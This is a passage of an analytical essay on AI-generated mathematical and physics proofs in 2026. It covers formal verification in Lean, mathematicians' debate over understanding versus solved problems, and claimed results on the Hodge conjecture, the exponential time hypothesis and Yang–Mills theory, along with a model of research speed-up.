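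OpenAI's model spent an estimated 12,000 hours producing the manuscripts, including failed attempts. That is about a fifth of the time the referees would need to check them. OpenAI can also run thousands of copies of the model at the same time.

Formal proof reduces the work of checking, which makes a high exam score less important. Suppose a system writes 100 convincing proofs, of which three are correct. Without formal proofs, referees would spend 8,000 hours finding those three. If the system had to write its proofs in Lean, the other 97 would fail to compile, and an expert would need only 12 hours to check the three remaining theorem statements. A 3% success rate would be a very poor exam result, but with a reliable checker it is enough to produce a steady supply of new theorems, provided that someone can pay for the failed attempts and has stated the problems correctly.

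## Is proving theorems all there is to mathematical research?

Before anyone can prove a statement, somebody has to think of it. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. It says that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. He started with cubes, then narrowed the question to whether the difference between successive cubes could be a cube. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. He couldn't see why none of these was a cube, so he took differences again, which gives 12, 18 and 24, and a third time, which always gives 6. He found by experiment that taking differences n times, starting from the nth powers, always gives the constant n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n). This didn't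 prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied polynomials, he understood them much better for having found the pattern himself.

He had chosen a question, replaced it with easier ones and formed a conjecture without proving anything. Professional mathematicians do these things too, and they also invent definitions, simplify proofs, explain them and train others. Premise 3 says that the abilities an exam tests are enough to surpass the best mathematicians at research. Whether that is true therefore depends on whether a system that can prove theorems can also do this other work.

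### Questions and guesses

Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the problems in the October release. They told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae.

The suspicion is plausible, but it is weak evidence. Authors often end a paper with specific questions they couldn't settle, and a model can collect these without inventing any. A result that contradicts expert opinion can also come from an ordinary question. Someone may have asked whether the experts' conjecture was true, and the model found that it was false.

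Posing questions is also much easier than choosing good ones. A short program can print a million questions that nobody has asked, such as whether the digits of 7^1,000,003 add up to a multiple of 13, but hardly any mathematician would want the answers. OpenAI published only results that it judged significant, so even if the model wrote the questions, people may have picked out the interesting ones afterwards. Claude's August result on the zeta zeros is better-documented but still modest evidence that a model can choose its own question.

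Forming a conjecture takes a sense of what is likely to be true. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery, describes physicists as relying on this sense long before they have a proof, and sometimes without ever finding one. It jokingly calls the method proof by "vibe" and asks how to make it reliable. On HorizonMath, models already guess formulas this way, and a program can test each guess immediately. Most conjectures have no such test, and people guess wrong too, as Erdős did with his conjecture about unit distances, which stood for eighty years before it was disproved.

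Some specialists regard conjecture generation as unfinished work. On 11 October, eight Chinese institutions launched a joint alliance for mathematics and AI, whose aims include generating conjectures, according to The Indian Express.

### New definitions

*On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1993 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston, gives an example of what a good definition does. To describe a certain kind of smooth shape, mathematicians once had to write five coordinates as functions of three variables and require at least one of ten determinants to be non-zero, with one determinant for each choice of three functions. They now call such a shape a "manifold". Thurston, who studied these shapes, wasn't sure the word gave experts any new insight, but it made their insights much easier to pass on.

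There is very little evidence that AI systems can invent definitions or theories of this importance. Epoch AI noted that, up to July 2026, even their most impressive results used known techniques. 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying the Financial Times, reports that Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. Terence Tao similarly attributed AI's success to "very mature theories and textbooks" in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

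But people also depend on inherited theory, and existing tests reward little besides using it. Models earn marks for answers on exams and mostly for proofs on lists of open problems, so a model that invented a useful definition along the way would get no credit for it. Mathematicians also need time to find out whether a definition is useful, so if one of the October manuscripts contained an idea as good as the manifold, nobody could be sure of it by December.

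### Explaining and teaching

AI systems have done worse at explaining their proofs than at finding them. Two weeks after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the paper on a favourite problem. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less critical of the papers he looked at, and thought they cited other people's work better.

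OpenAI describes these manuscripts as raw research data, so they may understate how well the model can explain a proof when asked. Some of the October families include alternative proofs, and Andreas Thom considered Astra's August result about groups elementary, which suggests that models can also simplify proofs.

Training researchers is harder to test because it takes years. In 2024 Tao compared OpenAI's o1 to a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. He later regretted the comparison because contributing to an existing project is a minor part of graduate study, and because students grow over those years while a given model does not. In *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Bumiller reports that by October 2026 Tao thought the rush of AI results was hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work. Tao and others want more human-centred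 training and stronger oral defences. Daniel Litt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a chance human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost".

### Thurston's argument

These complaints assume that a proof should leave people understanding something. Thurston's essay is the best-known defence of that view. He thought the question to start with was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems. He wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think more clearly and effectively about the subject, and that they are not trying to fill an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

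One of Thurston's examples is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof, which used a massive computer calculation, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. He thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that doubts about its correctness had little to do with it. He compared these people to beginners who print the first 10,000 primes and discover that they didn't really want the list.

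He also said that experts in the same specialism can often explain a major proof to each other in minutes, though the written version fills 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read. Readers who recognise the idea skip most of the text, much as someone who already understands toasters ignores the 16-page manual. This may partly explain why machine proofs are so hard to read. If a model uses an idea that its readers don't recognise, or combines familiar ideas in an unexpected order, they have to read the whole proof.

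*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote Thurston without the context. He was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised mathematics that offers insight without full proofs and had cited his work on geometrization, whose proof he never fully published. *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, by Jaffe and Quinn, called him a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be careful about generalising from his own experience to other people's needs. The dispute was therefore about understanding without a complete written proof. A machine proof in Lean can be complete, and so have the reliability that Jaffe and Quinn wanted, without giving anyone the understanding that Thurston wanted.

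### The medallists' letter and Tao's lecture

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration in which they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for "conceptual understanding and insight", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They argued that AI companies are pursuing different goals from mathematicians. Tao (2026) also posted the declaration on his blog, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and more than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

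The number of solved problems is a useful proxy for mathematical progress only while the two rise and fall together. People who try to solve a famous problem usually produce partial results and new methods that others can use even if the attempt fails. If a machine reaches the solution in 88 hours, the number of solved problems rises by one, but mathematicians may gain far fewer of these results and methods. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the letter, compares this to airdropping someone on the summit of Everest instead of having them climb it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

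The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a separate statement that the International Mathematical Union endorses, gives a practical reason for protecting human understanding. It states that mathematicians' expert knowledge is essential both for using mathematics effectively and for framing significant new questions.

Tao went further in *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's big release. According to The Indian Express, he argued that blindly pursuing more solved problems, and nothing else, has become "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long run. He described open problems as lighthouses that guide exploration but are not its destination. In his view, failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, and a machine that solves a problem too quickly may stop people from exploring other approaches. In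 September, in a passage Willison quotes, he had complained that good open problems were "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". He added that even a rumour about someone's project could now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas secret.

The Association for Human Mathematics responded more drastically to the October release, asking mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI. It called publishing more than 700 files at once a show of power rather than scholarship.

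So far the evidence of harm consists of a few episodes, above all the Navier–Stokes dispute, and the larger warning is about what could happen over many years. Even if the critics are right about the harm, this doesn't show that the systems are weak at research, because being extremely good at research could itself cause the harm.

### Has the standard moved?

Mathematicians have long treated the proof of a famous conjecture as the highest evidence of ability, and Alex Kontorovich took this for granted in his remark about an instant Fields Medal. Readers may fairly ask why proofs should count for less in the year machines began to produce them.

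M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he writes in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that universities and journals have rewarded producing papers for decades, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at it. Pachter (2026) similarly complains in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that the profession has not taken good care of its own students and ideas.

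Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he did not sign the medallists' letter because it seemed to make understanding the "right" priority. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, he writes, while others mainly want to understand and use problems to get there. He thinks it has been good to have both. (He discloses that OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him.)

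The letter's critics are right that a correct proof deserves the same credit whoever finds it, but a proof may be weaker evidence of other abilities when a machine finds it. A department that hires someone for proving a famous conjecture can expect that person to explain the proof, choose a sensible next problem and supervise students, because people with one of these abilities tend to have the others. The unreadable manuscripts suggest that this isn't yet true of machines. Premise 3 therefore remains unproven for the systems of 2026, even though they have proved theorems.

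The missing abilities may still be learnable. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without also improving at the rest of research. Jacob Hilton's account of training suggests that these abilities may come later, because a computer can check a proof immediately but nobody can quickly check whether a definition is fruitful. Developers could train models on referees' ratings of questions, or on how often later papers use a result. But ratings would be noisy, and a model trained on them might learn to write questions that only look deep. Later papers could take years to appear.

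Confident claims that machines can't acquire taste look risky too. Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people find proofs. Language models then learned to prove such theorems without the group's insights.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, the other contributor to the *Proofs and Prompts* page, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. He says mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. That proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no person had fully understood it when the startup Axiom Math formalised it in November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Axiom reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians had already accepted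 the proof without any one of them understanding all of it. But people wrote its parts, so a reader who got stuck on one could in principle ask a specialist, whereas a long machine proof may contain parts that nobody has ever understood.

### The Hodge case

Some people regretted the October release, but the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas said it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes proof. One of its manuscripts, a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, has already been useful to a specialist, although the specialist doubts that anyone understands it.

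The Hodge conjecture, which William Hodge presented in 1950, concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations and their topological features, such as the loops on a doughnut that can't shrink to a point. Features that meet a certain technical condition are called Hodge classes. The conjecture is that every Hodge class comes from combining smaller pieces that are also defined by polynomial equations. 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026) [Breaking: OpenAI takes another Millennium problem] compares this to finding an algebraic recipe for every natural texture of the shape, and reports that experts disagree about whether the conjecture is true.

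For an example, take the curve y² = x³ − x, where x and y are complex numbers. With one extra point at infinity, it forms the surface of a doughnut. Pairs (P, Q) of points on the curve form a four-dimensional shape, and equations pick out several surfaces inside it:

- the pairs in which P is fixed
- the pairs in which Q is fixed
- the pairs in which P = Q

For most curves of this type, these surfaces account for all the two-dimensional Hodge classes. But replacing (x, y) by (−x, iy), where i is the square root of −1, leaves this curve's equation true, and this additional symmetry creates one more independent Hodge class. The pairs in which Q is the image of P under that symmetry account for this class, so the conjecture holds here, as mathematicians have long known. OpenAI's claimed proof covers the higher-dimensional relatives of this example, called abelian varieties with complex multiplication.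 Their symmetries can create Hodge classes that don't come from any obvious equations.

A number theorist named Kim told the Financial Times that the proof had simplified his work by removing several technical difficulties, according to 72news.ru. He was glad, from a purely mathematical point of view, that the problem was solved. But in late November he still didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and he thought this put everyone in a very strange position. Experts had also not finished checking it.

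Using a theorem without understanding its proof is normal. Thurston recalled learning as a graduate student that he could cite accepted results without reading every paper behind them. Kim's position is unusual because there may be nobody he can ask about the proof. If the proof is wrong, the parts of his work that rely on it will fail too, unless he goes back to the harder route.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Kim's experience is consistent with this, even though he benefited from a proof that perhaps nobody understands. The theorem was useful to him only because he understood its statement and knew where his own work needed it.

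A proof that people understood could also help with the rest of the conjecture. Experts could judge whether its method extends to other shapes, or look for a counterexample where the method fails. In September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that OpenAI was close to solving the Hodge problem. The October release claimed only a special case, and until someone understands the argument, outsiders can't easily tell how much harder the remaining cases are.

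### Ability and value

Researchers can test whether a model can pose a good question or explain a proof, but no test of the model can answer whether a correct proof counts as mathematics if nobody understands it, because that is a question of value. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, asked The Indian Express whether a theorem that someone proves "in the woods", and that nobody can understand, counts as proven. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and would welcome useful truths from machines even if nobody understood them.

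Whether a system has superhuman research ability depends partly on human understanding, because that ability includes explaining, and an explanation succeeds only if its readers come to understand something. Even someone who sees no value in understanding for its own sake would have to check for it before calling a system superhuman at research. One check could be whether mathematicians who have read the system's account of a proof can use its method on a new problem.

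Thurston suggested, partly in fun, that mathematicians are "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". This definition settles too early whether a machine could be a mathematician, because it excludes even one that posed better questions than any person and trained a generation of students.

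## Which parts of the theoretical sciences could be automated, and how much faster would they move?

According to premise 4, the theoretical sciences are short of the ability to settle precisely stated problems. If a machine ended that shortage, the effects should be those Jacob Hilton forecasts in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He expects a "vastly superhuman" mathematical system to upend mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics. He expects progress on open problems to be widespread but uneven, since some are just out of reach of today's mathematicians and others may be impossible.

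Hilton expects smaller effects in fields further from pure reasoning. The largest practical effects might be in cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that software does what its designers intended), followed by experimental physics and computational chemistry. A lack of formal results isn't the main obstacle in most experimental sciences, so they would also need better robots and AI that can handle vaguer tasks. The wider economy would change even less. Hilton thinks world output could still be growing by less than 10% a year, because there is no quick, automatic way to check how well a business is run, and so no such check to train AI on. He also notes that AI companies' revenue in 2025 was around 0.01% of world output. Even if it grew tenfold every four years, it would reach only about 1% by 2033.

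Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that many parts of science combine engineering with mathematics, and that models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields within 12 months, according to Axios.

One of Hilton's readers, as the first section described, doubted that proofs are what mathematicians lack. Another thought the forecast might be too modest. Engineers who could state a problem exactly sometimes build and test prototypes instead, because that is cheaper than paying a mathematician for ten years. If stating a problem were enough to get it solved, a firm might go through dozens of designs a day for about $1,000, where each had once taken six months and $50,000. The commenter called this a Jevons effect, in which something becomes so cheap that people find new uses for it. He couldn't name an industry where it would happen, but someone replied with the example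 of protein design.

Superhuman ability in mathematics would carry over to programming only where somebody has stated exactly what the program should do, and most software has no such statement. A third reader argued more broadly that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer, because a formal proof is a kind of program.

The replies also quote a scenario that L Rudolf L published in February 2025. In it, an AI system solves a Millennium problem almost alone, with little immediate effect except more existential crises among doctoral students. This prediction was roughly right, although the scenario credited Google DeepMind. Scientists in the scenario also hand the theoretical part of almost any project to AI, mostly by 2026 and almost entirely by 2027. Whether scientists can do this now depends on what the theoretical part includes.

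### Five tasks in a theoretical project

Suppose a physicist wants to know how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres.

- **Framing:** she decides to ignore the air and treat gravity as constant.
- **Deriving:** she works out that the time is √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the strength of gravity.
- **Checking:** she goes over the algebra.
- **Interpreting:** she notices that the stone's weight doesn't appear in the formula, so heavy and light stones should land together.
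- **Comparing with data:** she drops a stone and finds that it takes about two seconds, as the formula predicts.

If she drops a feather instead, her derivation still has no errors and still passes the algebra check, but the prediction is badly wrong. The mistake was in how she framed the problem, and she could find it only by dropping the feather.

An exam like FrontierMath tests the ability to derive results. Pure mathematicians never have to compare a theorem with data, and theoretical computer scientists seldom do, but physicists have to compare their theories with data before long. Automation might therefore speed up Hilton's three sciences by very different amounts.

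### A hypothesis about hard puzzles

The clearest support for premise 4 comes from theoretical computer science. A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The solver has to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In the late 1990s, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and a colleague proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, meaning that for some fixed c above 0, no algorithm can always finish in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps.

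On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's model produced an algorithm that counts all the solutions in subexponential time, using modest memory. OpenAI dates the proof to 16 October and the Lean check to the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound on running time than the paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it still refutes the hypothesis.

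Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, were organising an independent review at the end of October. They stressed that nobody should take their involvement as certification.

A subexponential algorithm can still be too slow to use. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that needs 2^(20√n) steps for a puzzle with n variables would refute the hypothesis, because 20√n becomes a negligible fraction of n as n grows. But for any puzzle with fewer than 400 variables, it would be slower than trying every choice, and at 400 variables both methods would need 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could ever finish. OpenAI cautioned that finding better algorithms and making them practical "will require significant further research", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

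Researchers would notice the effects much sooner. Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to show that some other task, in databases or computational biology for instance, can't be done quickly. They typically translate 3-SAT puzzles into the other task, so that a fast method for that task would also solve 3-SAT quickly. If a fast method for 3-SAT exists, the translation is still correct but no longer shows that the other task is slow. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relays reporting by WIRED. The disproof doesn't directly break any encryption.

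The same thing may have happened to a paper that AI helped to inspire. In August, OpenAI listed five papers that followed from the unit distance result its model produced in May. One of them, by Saha, Xu and Ye, concerns the problem of finding the two points in a collection that are furthest apart. It shows that in spaces of enough dimensions, no method is much faster than comparing every pair, provided that a stronger form of the exponential time hypothesis is true. OpenAI's October algorithm, which came from a different model, would refute the stronger form too.

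For over 25 years, computer scientists had known exactly what they wanted to settle here and lacked only the answer. Premise 4 describes this kind of shortage. But an answer would also create a lot of work, because somebody would have to find out again how fast each of those other tasks can be done.

### The Unique Games Conjecture and two other hardness results

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a network in which each point needs a colour and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, a solution is easy to find, because choosing one point's colour fixes the rest, and the solver need only try each colour at that point. But suppose three points are all linked, the only colours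 are red and blue, and linked points must differ. If the first point is red, the second must be blue and the third red, which breaks the rule between the third and the first, so at most two of the three rules can hold.

Khot's conjecture is roughly that, with enough colours, no efficient algorithm can distinguish networks where nearly all the rules can hold at once from networks where hardly any can. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that a proof would establish the best efficient algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as seating wedding guests with conflicting requests.

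Khot's conjecture and the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis could both be correct, since a subexponential algorithm may be much too slow to count as efficient. They would affect researchers differently. By 2018 a series of papers had taken the field about halfway to a proof of the conjecture, and Boaz Barak of Harvard, once among its most vocal doubters, called the new work very strong evidence that it was true. A full proof would mostly confirm what many researchers already believed, and would give them a reason to stop looking for better algorithms for a large family of problems. IBTimes Australia reported in early October that mathematicians had not confirmed the claimed proof.

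Two of Astra's August results also set limits on what is possible. One shows that in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, it is hard to find even a grid point roughly nearest to a given location. This is relevant to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

The other is about games in which two players, who can't communicate, answer a referee's questions. Suppose the best strategy wins a round 90% of the time. If the referee plays 100 rounds one after another, the players' chance of winning them all is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if the referee asks all the questions at once, the players can coordinate their answers across rounds and do better. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* recounts Yuen's 2016 proof that even players who share quantum particles are less likely to win every round as the number of rounds, n, grows. His proof allowed that chance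 to fall slowly, like 1/n. Astra proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen was gratified that the argument begins where his own paper stopped. He presumed it was correct but needed time to digest it.

### A physics problem that people could state exactly

In theoretical physics, the strongest example of a machine supplying what people lacked is a paper from February 2026. Andrew Strominger of Harvard had been stuck on a conjecture about gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force. The conjecture concerned scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to compute the probability that particles interact in a particular way. Physicists had long assumed that a certain class of these amplitudes was zero in the simplest approximation.

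GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula showing that the amplitudes aren't always zero, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Strominger and three other physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

The physicists framed the problem. Strominger deliberately chose one that a joint effort had failed to solve but that he understood well enough to state clearly. Alex Lupsasca, one of the four physicists, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI, though he also works for OpenAI. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was nearly as positive, judging the result genuinely new but leaving open how far the method would generalise.

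### Proving that a theory exists

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is far longer and more technical than the gluon paper, but it may matter less to working physicists. Yang–Mills theory describes electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists can define it approximately by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, and they expect these approximations to converge to a definite theory as the grid becomes finer. The Clay Institute's Millennium problem is to prove that such a theory exists and has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

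*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on Peter Woit's blog about mathematics and physics, quotes an announcement in which OpenAI says its models produced a written existence proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. That is fast, given that Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had only that March presented, in *Formalization of QFT*, a proof-of-concept Lean construction of a much simpler theory, whose particles don't interact.

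According to Mint, the committee led by the physicist David Gross, which was withholding the 1,147-page proof, said on 10 November that it was satisfied with the existence part. Its members had checked that the roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem, but they did not claim to understand the written proof fully. They released the manuscript in late November after complaints about the secrecy.

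Woit disputes that this settles half of the Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official problem description, which rules out "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximate theories converge to a limit, but not that there is only one limit or what its particles are like. Similarly, the terms of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stay within fixed bounds, so one can always pick out terms that converge, but the limit could be either 0 or 1. Arthur Jaffe, Thurston's critic in the 1990s, co-wrote the official description and sits on the committee, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to ignorance of the rules.

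OpenAI also announced a rigorous construction of what it called a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. If he is right, OpenAI's description is wrong even if every line of the proof is correct. Lean can check that a theory follows from its definitions, but not whether the theory describes the physical world.

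Even an undisputed existence proof for Yang–Mills theory would change little for most physicists. Those who predict the outcomes of particle collisions would do the same calculations and compare them with the same measurements. The theory's predictions already match experiments extremely well, so many physicists never doubted its soundness, according to Hindustan Times. Edward Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint.

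He thinks a proof of the mass gap would be different, because it might explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. But he knows of no earlier work that would give a machine the kind of start Tadeusz Balaban's work gave this one, and he guesses that such a proof is far off.

Other physicists do aim for rigorous proof. The October release contains two papers that claim to settle the Haldane conjecture, which OpenAI published without peer review. The conjecture concerns chains of quantum magnets that tend to point the opposite way from their neighbours. Each magnet has a spin, a quantity that comes in multiples of one half. If the spin is a whole number, exciting the chain should take at least a fixed amount of energy, however long the chain is. Otherwise the minimum energy should shrink towards zero as the chain grows. Hal Tasaki of Gakushuin University, who began working on the conjecture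 almost 40 years ago, told Toyo Keizai that the release symbolised a historic turning point for mathematics and neighbouring fields.

### Physics without theorems

Rigorous proof is also rarer in physics than in mathematics. Michael Douglas writes that most results in theoretical physics are arguments that the community trusts rather than theorems, and that many have no rigorous proof within reach. His paper *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) codifies one such result, the Seiberg–Witten solution, in Lean, using principles of physical reasoning as axioms. This could make much more of physics checkable, but Lean doesn't check the axioms themselves, so physicists would still have to judge whether those principles are sound.

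Until then, physicists have no quick way to pick out the good results from many machine-written papers. When a reader asked Woit about a new AI-written paper on quantum gravity, he declined to spend time on it, though it may well contain a good idea. He replied that a mathematician who sees a Lean-checked proof of something new and important knows the paper is worth the effort, but a paper proposing a physical theory comes with no such signal. He has seen thousands of similar claims by people come to nothing.

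Quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, is an extreme case. Physicists haven't agreed on what they need to prove, and they can't easily reach the energies at which rival theories would differ. Vishnu Jejjala of Wits University in Johannesburg stresses that choosing the right physical principles is a different task from proving a stated theorem, according to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. His colleague Kevin Goldstein expects the best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but still thinks a theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely in the near future. If he is right about both, something other than ability must be limiting progress.

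### A formula for the speed-up

The table gives a rough division of labour at the end of 2026, based on the cases above and in earlier sections.

| Task | Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Theoretical physics |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Mostly people | People; for quantum gravity, without agreement |
| Deriving | Machines, for a growing share of stated problems | Machines, where people can state the calculation exactly |
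| Checking | Lean, once someone has checked the statement | Mostly people working by hand; Lean for a few results |
| Interpreting | People, often with difficulty | People, sometimes in open dispute |
| Comparing with data | Seldom necessary | Experiments, at their own pace |

To estimate the gain, suppose a project takes one unit of time and a machine does a share p of the work s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the machine's share now takes p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

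speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). A physicist who spends 30% of her time on derivations and could hand them all over would work at most about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). A specialist in proving theorems who could hand over 90% of the work would be up to 10 times as fast (1/0.1).

| Share automated | Machine 10 times as fast | Machine 100 times as fast | No limit on speed |
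|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, making the machine ten times faster gains almost nothing. This is the main reason to expect a near-perfect mathematical system to affect the theoretical sciences unevenly. However, the shares are guesses rather than measurements.

For the gluon paper, the proof took 12 hours, and the checking and writing took four physicists a week. If the proof had taken no time, the project would have finished half a day earlier. A group working in the same way could write at most about 50 such papers a year, even if it spent no time choosing problems.

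Machine-written proofs may also add work, because someone has to check them. Suppose this checking takes 30% as long as the original project. At p = 0.3 the whole gain disappears, since 1/(0.7 + 0.3) = 1. At p = 0.9 the maximum speedup falls from 10 to 1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 2.5.

### When cheap proofs change the work

The formula assumes that people go on doing the remaining tasks in the same way, which they probably wouldn't. A mathematician might spend two months choosing a question and ten months proving the answer. Automating the proof would make her six times as fast, according to the formula. But she chooses so carefully only because a poor choice would waste ten months. If a proof took an afternoon, she could try 50 half-considered questions in those two months, or 300 a year. Even if only one in 20 were interesting, she would have 15 interesting results a year instead of six.

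This is a small version of Terence Tao's idea of scanning a million statements, and it partly answers the objection that ideas are scarcer than proofs. Testing a bad idea would take little effort, so people could try more ideas, though they would still have to recognise the good ones. If she needed two days to understand each answer, she could get through only about 125 a year, and her interesting results would fall back to around six.

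The formula also assumes that the amount of work is fixed, but one answer can create more work. Disproving the exponential time hypothesis, for example, could reopen hundreds of questions. A field could therefore solve problems far faster than before and still end the year with more unsolved problems than it started with.

The formula also can't handle a problem that people might never have solved. Strominger said that his group might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. If they would have found it the next day, the machine saved a day, but if they never would have, there is no human time to divide by.

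### What a result costs, and who can get one

OpenAI estimates that its ten August solutions each cost about $200 in computing, not counting failed attempts, while its work on the Millennium problems reportedly cost millions. For the cheaper proofs, paying people can easily cost more than the computing. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for a mathematician, four physicists checking and writing for a 40-hour week would cost $9,600, or 48 times the average August solution.

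Many academics already use these systems. OpenAI (2026) counted almost 8.4 million messages a week to ChatGPT on advanced topics in science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users, including students and engineers. That is an average of between six and seven messages each, which suggests that most users wanted occasional help rather than handing over a research project. OpenAI later offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models.

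The models that outsiders can use may be well behind the ones that companies keep internal. About a month before OpenAI announced the quantum games result, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it made little progress. An internal version of Astra then solved it. A delay of a month or two in getting access to a better model could decide which researcher publishes first on a promising question.

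Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, doubts that ordinary academics will have systems comparable to those companies spend millions on. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, worries instead about powerful models becoming cheap. He told The Indian Express that if a model as good as a Fields Medallist cost $100 a month, "the journal economy will collapse".

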